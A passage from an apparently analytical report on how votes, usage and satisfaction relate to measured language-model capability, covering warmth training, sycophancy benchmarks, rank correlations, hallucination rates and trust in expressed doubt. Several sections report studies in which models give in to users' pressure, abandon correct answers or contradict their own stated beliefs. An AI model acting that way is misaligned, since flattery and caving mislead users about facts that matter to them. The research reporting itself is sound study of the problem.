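Any additional training can damage a model, so the team also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold versions' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. This suggests that warmth caused the damage, unless the cold style improved accuracy enough to offset any harm from the training itself.

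*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) adds a comparison that the earlier work lacked. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues trained three models on 15,870 ChatGPT conversations, once with the original answers and once with the answers rewritten to be warm. The table shows the average scores across the three models.

| Test | Before training | Unchanged answers | Warm answers |
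|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 56% | 49% | 50% |
| Medical questions (MedQA) | 64% | 59% | 59% |

On these tests, training on the unchanged answers hurt performance as much as training on the warm ones. The team attributes most of the loss to training on conversations that look very different from the test questions. But it used about ten times as many conversations as Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher did, which could have done more general damage, and the two studies had only one model in common. Researchers could settle the disagreement by training the same models on equal amounts of warm, cold and unchanged text.

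The same paper also has evidence that too much warmth can harm honesty. In a second experiment, the team trained the models on 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions. One set of answers was warm throughout, while the other was direct for mathematics, professional for medicine, firm when a user pressed for agreement, and warm for emotional support.

The warm set now did little harm to scores on common misconceptions. But scores on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts its own stated beliefs, fell for all three models, by 15 points on average. With the mixed set, MASK scores rose by about 2 points on average. According to the abstract, warmth is "not the root cause" of lost reliability, which fits the factual tests better than the MASK results. The mixed set also taught the models to be firm, so its advantage may come from that firmness as well as from being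 less warm.

Warmth training may also affect safety, but the evidence is mixed. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) reports that warmth training made models easier to trick into producing harmful content. Cheung and Yang propose training on conversations in which the user is disagreeable and the assistant stays warm and calms things down. The model then sees examples of kindness that don't depend on giving the user what they want.

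### Warm answers that disagree

Tone can be part of an answer's quality. Someone frightened by a diagnosis may need an answer that acknowledges the fear as well as giving the facts. In a July 2026 exchange in *Science*, quoted by the blog Simanaitis Says (2026), a critic named Meng argued that reducing sycophancy could also make models seem less empathetic and less usable. Cheng's team replied that people use the same assistant as an adviser, an editor and a source of neutral opinions, so no single human standard fits it perfectly.

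The benchmark *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) supports part of Meng's concern. The team had a model play users who pressed eight recent models for agreement over five messages. Another model judged whether the tested models gave in without good reason and, separately, whether they ignored or misrepresented what users had shared about their feelings. The team ran the test with a basic instruction and with one to put accuracy first. It also tested four of the models with an instruction to be firm on facts and proportionately warm.

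| Instruction | GPT-6 Astra: sycophantic | GPT-6 Astra: cold | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash: cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 27.4% | 0.9% | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Firm and warm | 8.2% | 0.9% or less | 24.9% | 0.9% |

Telling the models to put accuracy first made them much less sycophantic but also colder. When the instruction asked for both accuracy and kindness, both models were far less sycophantic than usual without becoming cold, though Gemini still failed a quarter of the sycophancy scenarios. A company therefore doesn't have to choose between a kind model and an honest one, although asking for both makes the model somewhat less firm than putting accuracy first.

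Pulipaka and colleagues wrote the combined instruction to score well under their own rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. The users were simulated, and real people might be less satisfied with a warm answer that disagrees with them than the judge's scores suggest. Cheng's experiments give some reason to expect this, since agreement raised people's ratings a lot and a friendly tone had little effect.

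With the basic instruction, 94% of the sycophancy failures came after the first reply. Most people on Arena vote after a single exchange, so they would rarely see a model abandon a correct answer under pressure. Someone who has a long conversation with the same model about a family dispute is much more likely to see this happen.

### Choosing a personality from a menu

OpenAI concluded from the April rollback that "a single default can't capture every preference". ChatGPT users can now choose a base style, such as Friendly, and adjust characteristics such as warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI also continues to change the default. In January 2026, it made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational and better at adapting its tone to context, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Companion services such as Replika and Character.ai go further and design their models for friendship or romance.

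A menu of personality settings lets people who miss GPT-4o's manner have something like it without imposing it on everyone else. It could also let people choose a more sycophantic model without realising it. OpenAI's retirement notice mentions controls for warmth and enthusiasm but none for how readily the model agrees with users, and a setting meant to change only the tone may change that too.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that telling a model to be warm could reduce its accuracy, though less consistently than training it to be warm did. One model's accuracy fell by as much as 14 points when users stated false beliefs. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues found that a general instruction to be warm lowered GPT-4o-mini's trivia score from 73% to 62%. Of the eight instructions they tried, the one with the best trivia score asked for warmth on emotional matters and directness on factual ones.

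A Friendly setting that works like that last instruction might not reduce accuracy. Companies could show whether it does by publishing error rates for each setting, including on questions where the user states a false belief. A subscriber can roughly test this by asking about something they know well, claiming to believe a wrong answer, and comparing the replies under two settings.

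## How closely do these signals follow measured capability?

Among the newest models, votes and usage follow measured capability only loosely. Votes and benchmark scores agree when the differences between models are large. For example, Arena (2026) ranks OpenAI's original GPT-4, from March 2023, 307th of 427 models, and no benchmark in current use would put it near the top. But few people choose between this year's models and those of 2023. Among the leading companies' best models, Arena's ranking only weakly matches that of a well-known benchmark index, and the ranking by use on OpenRouter hardly matches the index.

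### Seven companies in two rankings

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 when they put everything in the same order, −1 when one reverses the other, and close to 0 when they have nothing to do with each other. For *n* items, it is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *d* is the difference between an item's two ranks.

On September 4, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked seven companies by their best model on its Intelligence Index. The table compares that order with each company's highest text rating on Arena. The ratings with style control come from Arena's (2026) ranking and full table of November 18. Those without it come from Arena's table of October 27. To keep the comparison fair, the table leaves out models that arrived later in the autumn, such as Gemini 4 and Claude Opus 5.5. Each company's place among the seven is in brackets.

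| Company | Place on the index | Arena, with style control | Arena, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1,504 (1) | 1,513 (1) |
| OpenAI | 2 | 1,485 (5) | 1,472 (6) |
| Meta | 3 | 1,498 (2) | 1,491 (3) |
| SpaceXAI (Grok) | 4 | 1,475 (7) | 1,451 (7) |
| Moonshot (Kimi) | 5 | 1,487 (4) | 1,475 (4) |
| Z.ai (GLM) | 6 | 1,482 (6) | 1,474 (5) |
| Google | 7 | 1,497 (3) | 1,498 (2) |

With style control, the differences in rank are 0, −3, 1, −3, 1, 0 and 4. Their squares add up to 36, so:

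ρ = 1 − (6 × 36) / (7 × 48) = 1 − 216/336 ≈ 0.36

Without style control, the squared rank differences add up to 52 and the correlation is 0.07. Google and OpenAI account for most of the disagreement in both columns. Voters liked Google's models much more than the index would predict, and OpenAI's much less.

Neither number is precise. With seven items, a correlation has to reach about 0.79 before chance is an unlikely explanation, so these figures are compatible with either no relationship or a fairly strong one. Meta leads Google by one point in the style-controlled column, and if they swapped places, the correlation would fall from 0.36 to 0.21.

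Ranks also make small differences look large. OpenAI comes fifth of seven, but it trails Anthropic by only 19 points, so its model should win about 47% of votes between the two. A user who picked OpenAI's model because of the index would be making only a small mistake by Arena's measure, and the reverse is also true.

Style control brings Arena closer to the index here. Its first use in 2024 had a similar effect. Li and colleagues reported that it moved two small models below most frontier models.

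Style control doesn't always bring Arena's ratings closer to measured capability, though. Claude Fable 5.1 beat Claude Fable 5 by 53 to 50 on the next version of the index, according to Artificial Analysis. Arena's raw ratings also put Fable 5.1 ahead, by 22 points, but with style control it is two points behind. Perhaps Anthropic improved how the model organises an answer, and the correction discounted that improvement as style.

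### Why old models make a correlation look good

Add seven old models to the table, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, and suppose both rankings put them at the bottom in the same order. They add nothing to the sum of squares, which stays at 36, but *n* rises from 7 to 14:

ρ = 1 − 216 / (14 × 195) ≈ 0.92

The rankings still disagree just as much about the seven models people might want to use. Nearly all of a 0.92 correlation would come from comparisons that buyers don't need to make, even though it would look like proof that votes track capability.

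Statisticians call this range restriction. If two measures have a correlation *r* across a wide group, and a narrower group has only a fraction *u* of the wide group's spread on one of them, the correlation within the narrow group should be roughly:

*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

On November 22, the top 15 models on Arena lay within 34 points of each other. The top 316 models in the table Arena published four days earlier covered 255 points. If we treat those ranges as a measure of spread, *u* is about 0.13, and a correlation of 0.95 across the larger group would shrink to about 0.38 among the top 15. This estimate is rough because the formula assumes that the two measures have a straight-line relationship with equal scatter throughout. It does show that the correlation at the top could be low even if nothing is wrong with the votes, because the models there may differ too little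 for the difference to be detected.

Arena's margins of error support the same conclusion. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was tenth in the November 18 table, but its true place could have been from fourth to 21st. OpenAI's highest-ranked model was 23rd, with a range from 13th to 34th. The first-place model on November 22 is expected to beat the 15th-place model only 55% of the time.

The top of the index is crowded too. Artificial Analysis (2026) noted in July that one or two companies at a time had led for most of the time since late 2022. Since early June, four more companies had come within single digits of first place, and six new entries had arrived in eight days. With so many models so close, the correlation between any two rankings will depend partly on the week in which it is calculated.

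How closely these signals follow measured capability will also depend on what people are asking for. On November 22, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked eighth on Arena's overall text ranking, with 1,502 points, but first in creative writing, with 1,525 (Arena, 2026).

Published studies report higher correlations, usually from models that differ much more. In *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models from NLP Benchmarks* (2025), Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues compared 160 benchmarks with the preferences of more than 2,000 people. Most correlated strongly with those preferences. But the study covered only four models, all from Meta's Llama 2 family, and the largest had ten times as many parameters as the smallest. Almost any test of skill would rank those four by size, and so would most people. The exceptions are more informative. People's ratings correlated negatively with the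 benchmarks on a few kinds of conversation, including ones designed to test safety and draw out dishonest answers.

Caoui's analysis of Arena votes is better evidence because it covers more models and holds style constant. It found a clear link between votes and benchmark scores, but a model with a ten-point lead on the index still lost more than 40% of the time.

### Usage follows something else

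Usage on OpenRouter follows scores even less closely. Among five developers, Anthropic had the highest-scoring model on the September index, followed by OpenAI, Z.ai, Alibaba (which makes Qwen) and DeepSeek. In the week beginning October 19, according to OpenRouter, DeepSeek received 26.5% of text requests, OpenAI 18.5%, Z.ai 10.7%, Anthropic 5.5% and Qwen 4.7%. For these five, the Spearman rank correlation between score and usage is −0.3.

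That number is also sensitive to small changes. DeepSeek released a new model after the September index, and moving it up one place on the index would raise the correlation to 0.1. But no plausible adjustment produces a close match. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first on the September index, but neither was among the ten most used models over the 30 days to late October. GLM-5.3 Flash scored 11 points lower and was the second most used, with 50.7 trillion tokens.

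Most of this comes from price, but some of it comes from how OpenRouter counts. It ranks two versions of the same DeepSeek model separately, and several of the busiest models are free. Space Bunny Alpha ranked third for the month with 46.9 trillion tokens, but its maker had not identified itself, so developers weren't choosing it for its brand. OpenRouter warns on its page that these totals show how much people use a model, "not which model is best for a task".

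Consumers' choices lag behind measured capability. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led its capabilities index for about a year after March 2023. The longest lead since, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Someone who settled on ChatGPT in 2023 chose the assistant with the best model and had a year to get used to it. The lead now changes more often than most people switch assistants. In YouGov's tracking, ChatGPT is still the favourite of more than five times as many Americans as Claude, even though Claude's best model matched or beat OpenAI's on the indexes this autumn. Market share may therefore be a reasonable guide to which company led two or three years ago.

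### Users can only reward what they notice

Arena votes, satisfaction scores and decisions to stay with an assistant all depend on how people judge its answers. If people can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, greater accuracy won't improve any of these signals.

Suppose model A answers 90% of questions correctly and model B 80%, and their mistakes are independent. Only A is right on 18% of questions and only B is right on 8%. On the other 74%, both are right or both are wrong, so accuracy can't separate them. The table shows how often A would win a vote, depending on how often voters notice when only one model is right. The last column assumes that B also has a more attractive style, which wins it 60% of the votes that accuracy doesn't decide.

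| Differences in accuracy that voters notice | A wins, same style | A wins, B more attractive |
|---|---|---|
| All | 55% | 48% |
| Half | 52.5% | 44% |
| None | 50% | 40% |

B makes twice as many mistakes as A, yet it wins the vote throughout the last column, even when voters notice every mistake. As models improve, both answer a larger share of questions correctly, so voters must decide more contests on something other than accuracy. This would make votes a worse guide to accuracy among the best models than among poor ones, even if voters were equally careful with both.

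Votes also reflect preferences unrelated to the answers. Since March 2026, Arena has turned a tenth of its ordinary one-to-one chats into comparisons partway through. Arena found that people in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage when they came from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. Arena now estimates both effects and removes them from its ratings, but users who compare two assistants at home don't have this correction.

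In 2024, Wen and colleagues found that training a model on human approval made people more likely to accept its wrong answers. More recent studies suggest that length and fluency still mislead people when answers are hard to check.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed people a model's answers to difficult questions, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People were overconfident in the answers, and they were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than the model's internal probabilities were. Longer explanations made people more confident, but the answers were no more accurate and people were no better at judging them. The study used older models. Current models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes may be harder to spot.

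Medical advice is a harder test, because few patients can check it. For *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 300 people rate answers written by doctors and by a model. Physicians had already sorted the model's answers into accurate and inaccurate ones. Participants could not reliably tell who had written which answers, and they rated the inaccurate AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers. The doctors had written theirs for an online health service, and if those were brief, the ratings may partly reflect length.

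Arena voters do mark down badly wrong answers, but their votes are a poor way to tell a model that is right 95% of the time from one that is right 98% of the time.

### Developers who thought they were faster

Experts can also misjudge a tool, even on their own work. The best-known evidence is a randomised trial by METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do. Becker, Rush and colleagues published it in July 2025 as *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*.

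Sixteen experienced developers supplied 246 real tasks from large software projects that they had worked on for years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used the coding tool Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to cut their time by 24% and believed afterwards that it had cut it by 20%.

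The uncertainty range for the slowdown was 2% to 39%, so its size is unclear, but even the low end is far from a 20% saving. The sample was also unusual because the participants knew their code extremely well, which left AI less to add, and many had little experience with Cursor. The result is therefore weak evidence about beginners or work on unfamiliar code.

The gap between belief and measurement is more general than the slowdown. It may arise because a developer does each task only once, with or without AI, and never sees how long it would have taken the other way. Waiting for a model and correcting its work may also feel less tiring than writing code, which would make the time seem shorter. The sixteen specialists were wrong about even the direction of the effect, so a survey that asks people whether an assistant saves them time measures how long the work felt.

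METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and described the results in February 2026. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for ten of the original developers and 4% less for 47 new recruits. Both estimates are consistent with no effect, with uncertainty ranges from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second.

In the second trial, between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI, a problem the first trial had mostly avoided. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the true savings are likely to be larger than the estimates. METR thinks developers were benefiting more from AI by early 2026 than a year before, but it considers the new data weak evidence of how much more, and it decided to redesign the experiment.

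Developers who refuse to work without AI clearly prefer using it, but that doesn't show that it saves them time. Developers in the first trial liked AI too, and many kept using Cursor afterwards. Those in the later trial may well be right that AI saves them time, since models have improved enormously since early 2025 and can now complete software tasks many times longer on METR's own tests. The later trial could have confirmed this, but its results were less precise because the participants were already convinced.

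### When failure is visible

Users can spot some mistakes within seconds and without expertise, such as a program that won't start or a web page that comes up blank. Signals from tasks where mistakes are this obvious should follow capability more closely than votes on essays or medical advice.

Since June 2026, Arena's Agent Arena has ranked models on longer tasks by what happens during the work, such as whether users download the resulting files, express disapproval or ask for another attempt. A download is better evidence than a vote in one respect, because the person presumably wants to use the file, but it doesn't prove that the file is correct.

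Measures of behaviour can have their own flaws, as two corrections Arena made this autumn show. One score, meant to measure how well a model responds to correction, counted only whether the model fixed a mistake right after the user pointed it out. A model that made more mistakes therefore had more chances to earn credit, and one that got things right the first time earned none. Another score measured how quickly a model recovered after a failed command, so a model whose commands never failed got no credit. Arena rewrote both scores, and many models moved on the second.

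Code can run and pass every test but still be bad, so visible success is a limited signal of quality. METR reported in March 2026 that maintainers of several open-source projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that had passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. A professional programmer might notice that a fix is clumsy or breaks the project's conventions, but someone who can't read code would see only that the small app they asked for works.

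So the same user may be a good judge of a model's work on one task and a poor judge on another. Users can tell for themselves whether a translation sounds natural in their own language, whether a joke is funny, or whether a spreadsheet opens. They may not find out for years, if ever, whether a contract clause is enforceable.

### Perhaps the benchmarks are wrong

All of this assumes that the index is the true measure and that the votes need explaining. A defender of Arena could argue instead that if millions of people prefer Google's models and the index ranks Google seventh, the index may be missing what makes a model useful.

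Benchmark makers keep finding faults in their own work. In its September 4 update, Artificial Analysis fixed a grading system that had counted some slow but correct code as a failure, and re-anchored two of its scales. Days later, it replaced one coding test with a harder version and added one on automating office workflows. Fable 5.1, which had been alone in first place, was then tied with GPT-6 Astra, though neither model had changed.

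Testers may not be sure which model they have tested. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's protective policies sent some of their requests to a weaker model under the same name. On the coding benchmark ProgramBench, this happened to every request. The resulting score might be a fair guide to the product for users whose requests also trigger the switch, but it would be worthless as a measure of Claude Fable 5 itself.

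A model that answers correctly on its own can still fail to help the people who use it. In *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and where to go for help. On their own, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using those models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group that used whatever method they normally would. Users left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from the model's reply. A benchmark that gives the model all the facts would miss both problems, which ordinary users often meet.

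One way to settle the matter is to add a third measure, such as Epoch AI's hand-graded tasks. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied on those in October, as they had on the September index. On Arena, though, Fable 5.1 had 1,502 points in mid-November and no OpenAI model had more than 1,485, so for that pair the votes disagree with the other two measures. For their successors, Epoch's own index was the measure that disagreed, because it didn't show the lead Fable 5.2 had in the hand grading.

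Two comparisons are too few to settle which measure to trust, but they make it hard to believe that either votes or benchmarks are always the better guide. The objection holds where voters know things that the benchmark leaves out, such as whether an answer was clear or its tone suited the occasion, but not where they missed errors, because a flawed benchmark doesn't make a wrong answer good.

### What each signal is good for

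The evidence ratings in this table apply only to the link between each signal and capability. Pew's figures on how many people use ChatGPT, for example, are excellent, but they are almost no help in judging how good its model is.

| Signal | What it follows well | What it misses | Evidence of a link to capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena rank | Large differences in ability; badly wrong answers | Small factual errors; the true order of the top ten or so | Strong across all models, weak among the leaders |
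| Satisfaction | Whether a product meets its users' expectations | Mistakes users don't notice; time lost without their realising; the effect of flattery | Weak: surveys disagree on the order, and experiments show that agreeing with users raises ratings |
| Market share | Early leads, habit and default apps | Which company has improved recently | Weak: reliable counts in some surveys, but many causes besides quality |
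| Token share | Price, and which models are good enough for bulk work | Spending, number of users, and quality on the hardest tasks | Weak: detailed records, but from a single marketplace |
| Reviews | Visible strengths and faults on the reviewer's own tasks | Rare errors, and anything the reviewer didn't try | Very weak: mostly individual accounts |
| Brand trust | How well people know a company, and whether they already use it | Differences between one company's models | Weak: false descriptions changed people's opinions of a model before they had used it |

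## Do users prefer a model that admits what it does not know?

In a single exchange, people tend to find a model more convincing when it sounds sure. Consistent with this, tentative answers score slightly lower on Arena. Yet when Awan and colleagues asked users what frustrated them most, hallucination was the most common complaint. These findings probably conflict partly because users see an "I don't know" immediately but may never discover a confident mistake. After months of use, people might prefer the model that guesses less, but we have very little evidence on that.

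### Honesty, calibration and abstention

A model is honest when what it says matches its own best estimate of the truth, so an honest model can still be wrong. It is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. It abstains when it says "I don't know" instead of guessing.

Honesty, calibration and abstention don't always occur together. A model that is nearly certain of a false date and says so is honest but poorly calibrated. A model that could answer a question about an election but says it doesn't know, to avoid an argument, is abstaining dishonestly.

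Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 70 of them are right. It is overconfident by 20 points. If it gives another 100 answers with 60% confidence and 55 are right, it is overconfident by 5 points on those. The expected calibration error averages these gaps, weighting each by its share of the answers:

(100/200) × 20 + (100/200) × 5 = 12.5 points

A model can be well calibrated without helping users decide which answers to check. If the model had given each of the first 100 answers a confidence of 70%, it would have been perfectly calibrated on them, but nobody could have used those scores to tell the 70 right answers from the 30 wrong ones. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, often with the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and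 1 is perfect.

### How AA-Omniscience counts guesses

The best figures for current models come from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge run by Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Each question had a short, exact answer that only an expert was likely to know. The models could not search the web and were told that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer. Another model marked each response as correct, partly correct, wrong or not attempted.

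The hallucination rate leaves out the correct answers:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + not attempted)

A model's hallucination rate is its number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions it got wrong or abstained on, not by all the answers it gave. Suppose model A gets 40 of 100 questions right and 15 wrong, and abstains on 45. Its rate is 15/60, or 25%. Model B gets 80 right and 12 wrong, and abstains on 8, so its rate is 12/20, or 60%. B answers twice as many questions correctly as A and gives fewer wrong answers, but its rate is more than twice as high because it abstains less often when it can't answer correctly.

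A model with a high hallucination rate can also be much worse than its accuracy suggests. In 2025, GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 81%, while Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, got 16% right and had a rate of 26%. GPT-5 therefore answered about 49% of the questions wrong and Haiku about 22%. But if we leave out partly correct responses, 44% of GPT-5's answers were right and 42% of Haiku's. Haiku's answers were no more reliable than GPT-5's, but it gave fewer of them, which is useful if the assistant then looks up what the model didn't know.

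Knowing facts and judging when to answer seem to be partly separate skills. Jackson and colleagues found that larger open-weight models got more questions right but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates.

A model could get a rate of 0% by never answering anything. Artificial Analysis therefore also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. No model in the 2025 paper refused every question, but one that did would still have ranked fourth on this score with 0, because only three of the 36 models scored above zero.

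The test measures abstention better than it measures calibration or honesty. It doesn't measure how confident models are, so a wrong answer given with 95% confidence counts the same as one given with 40% confidence. It also can't show whether a model believed its wrong answer. Because the questions are hard and the models can't search, a rate of 50% doesn't mean that an assistant gives wrong answers to half of people's everyday questions.

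### Do models that guess less win more votes?

Artificial Analysis revised the test in October 2026, mainly by replacing questions that had become too easy and correcting faulty ones. The table compares results on the new version with Arena's overall ranking for November 9 to 15, as reported in IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives the rates for the Gemini models and Opus 5.5, and its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra.

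| Model | Hallucination rate | Questions right | Questions wrong | Arena score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | 2% | 1,522 (2nd) |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | 5% | 1,526 (1st) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65% | 17% | 1,507 (4th) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 69% | 68% | 22% | 1,502 (top 8) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | no figure | no figure | not yet ranked |

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives Fable 5.1 an accuracy of 68%, the highest on the list at the start of November, and a net score of 46. It must therefore have got about 22% of the questions wrong, which is 69% of those it didn't get right. It guessed more often than any other model in the table.

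The two models that guess least rank first and second on Arena, but this is very weak evidence that voters prefer them for that reason. If Arena scores were unrelated to guessing, the two that guess least would still be the top two of these four ranked models one time in six. Both are also Google models, so voters may like something else about how Google's models write. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88% on the older questions, yet it was also first on Arena when Google released it in November 2025. OpenAI's results are inconclusive too. GPT-6 Astra had the same 50% rate as Opus 5.5, but no OpenAI model scored above 1,485 in mid-November.

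The effort settings also differ. The hallucination rates for the Claude models are for maximum effort, while Arena tested Opus 5.5 at high effort.

The ranking shows that a model can guess very little on this test and still win votes. But Arena's voters probably didn't see much of that restraint, because they don't usually tell a model that abstaining is better than being wrong, and many of their questions don't have a single factual answer.

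Usage would be an even worse guide. Google first gave both Gemini 4 models only to selected users, and it launched Carbon at half price. Any difference in use between those models and Claude could easily come from access or price.

Companies can change these rates quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's rate had fallen from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose modestly. On the revised questions, OpenAI's rate then rose from 50% with GPT-6 Astra to 59% with GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's rate rose from Argon to Carbon, but Carbon got ten more questions right per hundred and only two or three more wrong, a trade that many users would accept.

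Someone who compares only overall scores would see little of this. Avoiding hallucinations counts for 5% of the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). If GPT-6.2 Astra cut its hallucination rate from 59% to Carbon's 11% and nothing else changed, its index score would rise by only about 2.4 points. That could still change its rank among closely matched models. Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Neon, scored one point higher than Carbon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

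### What people make of "I'm not sure"

Experiments can isolate the effect of expressed doubt by changing only the wording of an answer. They are useful partly because models don't express enough doubt on their own. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) warned that models systematically fail to convey uncertainty, so people may rely too heavily on wrong answers.

Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at judging them. Their experiments, with 301 Americans, also tested expressions of doubt. Among the 122 participants who saw ordinary explanations, confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal probabilities. The internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful that was missing from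 the explanations.

The other 179 people saw answers that included "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", regardless of the model's actual confidence. Each step down in stated certainty made people less confident that the answer was right.

The team then simulated a model that expresses the right amount of doubt by keeping only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. For those ratings, people's estimates were closer to the truth, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

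Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, however. They could rely only on the model's explanation and their own knowledge, and most were not experts. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Learning that an answer is doubtful helps only if a person can find a better one, and these participants usually couldn't.

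In a 2024 experiment, Kim, Liao and colleagues gave 404 people medical questions, some with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers began with wording such as "I'm not sure, but", people had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often, and their own answers were more accurate. They still accepted some of its wrong answers. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

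Both experiments used models that are now old, but people may read "I'm not sure" in much the same way whichever model wrote it. The results are harder to apply to the choice of an assistant, because people can lose confidence in a doubtful answer, as they should, without wanting to use a different model. They might even trust the model more for admitting doubt, as they might trust a doctor who says which of her diagnoses are uncertain.

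If a new version of a model correctly warns users about its weakest answers, their average trust in its answers may fall. A company that asks users "How much do you trust this answer?" could therefore mistake an improvement for a failure. To learn whether users prefer the new version, the company would have to let them choose between the two versions after seeing how often each was right.

### Learning which model to trust

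People who use a model repeatedly can compare its confidence with what turns out to be true. In 2023, Dhuliawala and colleagues studied this with a game in which people chose how much to bet on a system's answers to a series of questions. A few confident wrong answers damaged people's trust, which recovered very slowly. Players also did worse afterwards, so an overconfident system can lose users' trust even in its correct answers.

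This is good evidence that people notice bad calibration when they find out the results. A bet is settled within seconds, but someone who asks an assistant about tenancy law may never learn that the answer was wrong. The three-week study of sycophancy by Ibrahim and colleagues was closer to how people normally use an assistant, but it varied how much the model agreed with people rather than how much doubt it expressed. Most of the personal topics also had no answer that participants could check.

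A simple calculation shows why it matters whether users discover a model's mistakes. In the earlier example, one model gets 70 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong, while a more cautious version gets 65 right and 10 wrong and abstains on 25. Suppose each "I don't know" counts as 1 unit of annoyance, each mistake the user discovers counts as 5, and each mistake they never discover counts as 0.

| Share of mistakes the user discovers | Annoyance with the version that guesses | Annoyance with the cautious version |
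|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 | 30 |
| 25% | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| 50% | 75 | 50 |
| 100% | 150 | 75 |

A user who notices only one in ten of a model's mistakes will prefer the version that guesses, although it gives them three times as many wrong answers. Users will prefer the cautious version only if they notice more than a quarter of the mistakes. If a mistake they notice annoys them ten times as much as an "I don't know", that threshold falls to one in eight.

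The same person can therefore sincerely want accuracy and still reward guessing. They remember the invented citation that embarrassed them at work when they answer a survey about what frustrates them. But when they compare two answers on Arena, they see that only one helps, and they can't see most of its mistakes.

Penalising hesitant answers can also be a sensible way to get accurate ones. People who know a subject usually sound surer than people who don't, so a reader who can't check an answer may reasonably treat hesitation as a warning. This works badly with a model that sounds just as sure when it is guessing. The Arena results partly fit this explanation, since the penalty for tentative answers was about half as large when Fradkin and colleagues compared equally accurate answers.

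If this account is right, preferences should differ between tasks. Programmers, whose code fails when a model invents a function, should come to value a model that admits when it doesn't know one, while people asking about history or nutrition may keep preferring the confident model. A company could test this by randomly giving new users one of two versions that differ only in how readily they admit they don't know. It would tell half of each group which answers had been wrong. After a month, it would let everyone switch versions and count how many did.

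An assistant can also make abstention less annoying by searching for facts the model doesn't know, so that the user gets a slower answer instead of none. In the example above, if searching turned 20 of the 25 abstentions into right answers, the cautious version would be less annoying to anyone who discovered more than one mistake in 20.

### Useful doubt and blanket disclaimers

A model's doubt is useful to users when it appears more often in wrong answers than in right ones and identifies the part that might be wrong. A general warning such as "AI can make mistakes" applies to every answer, so it doesn't help users decide which ones to check.

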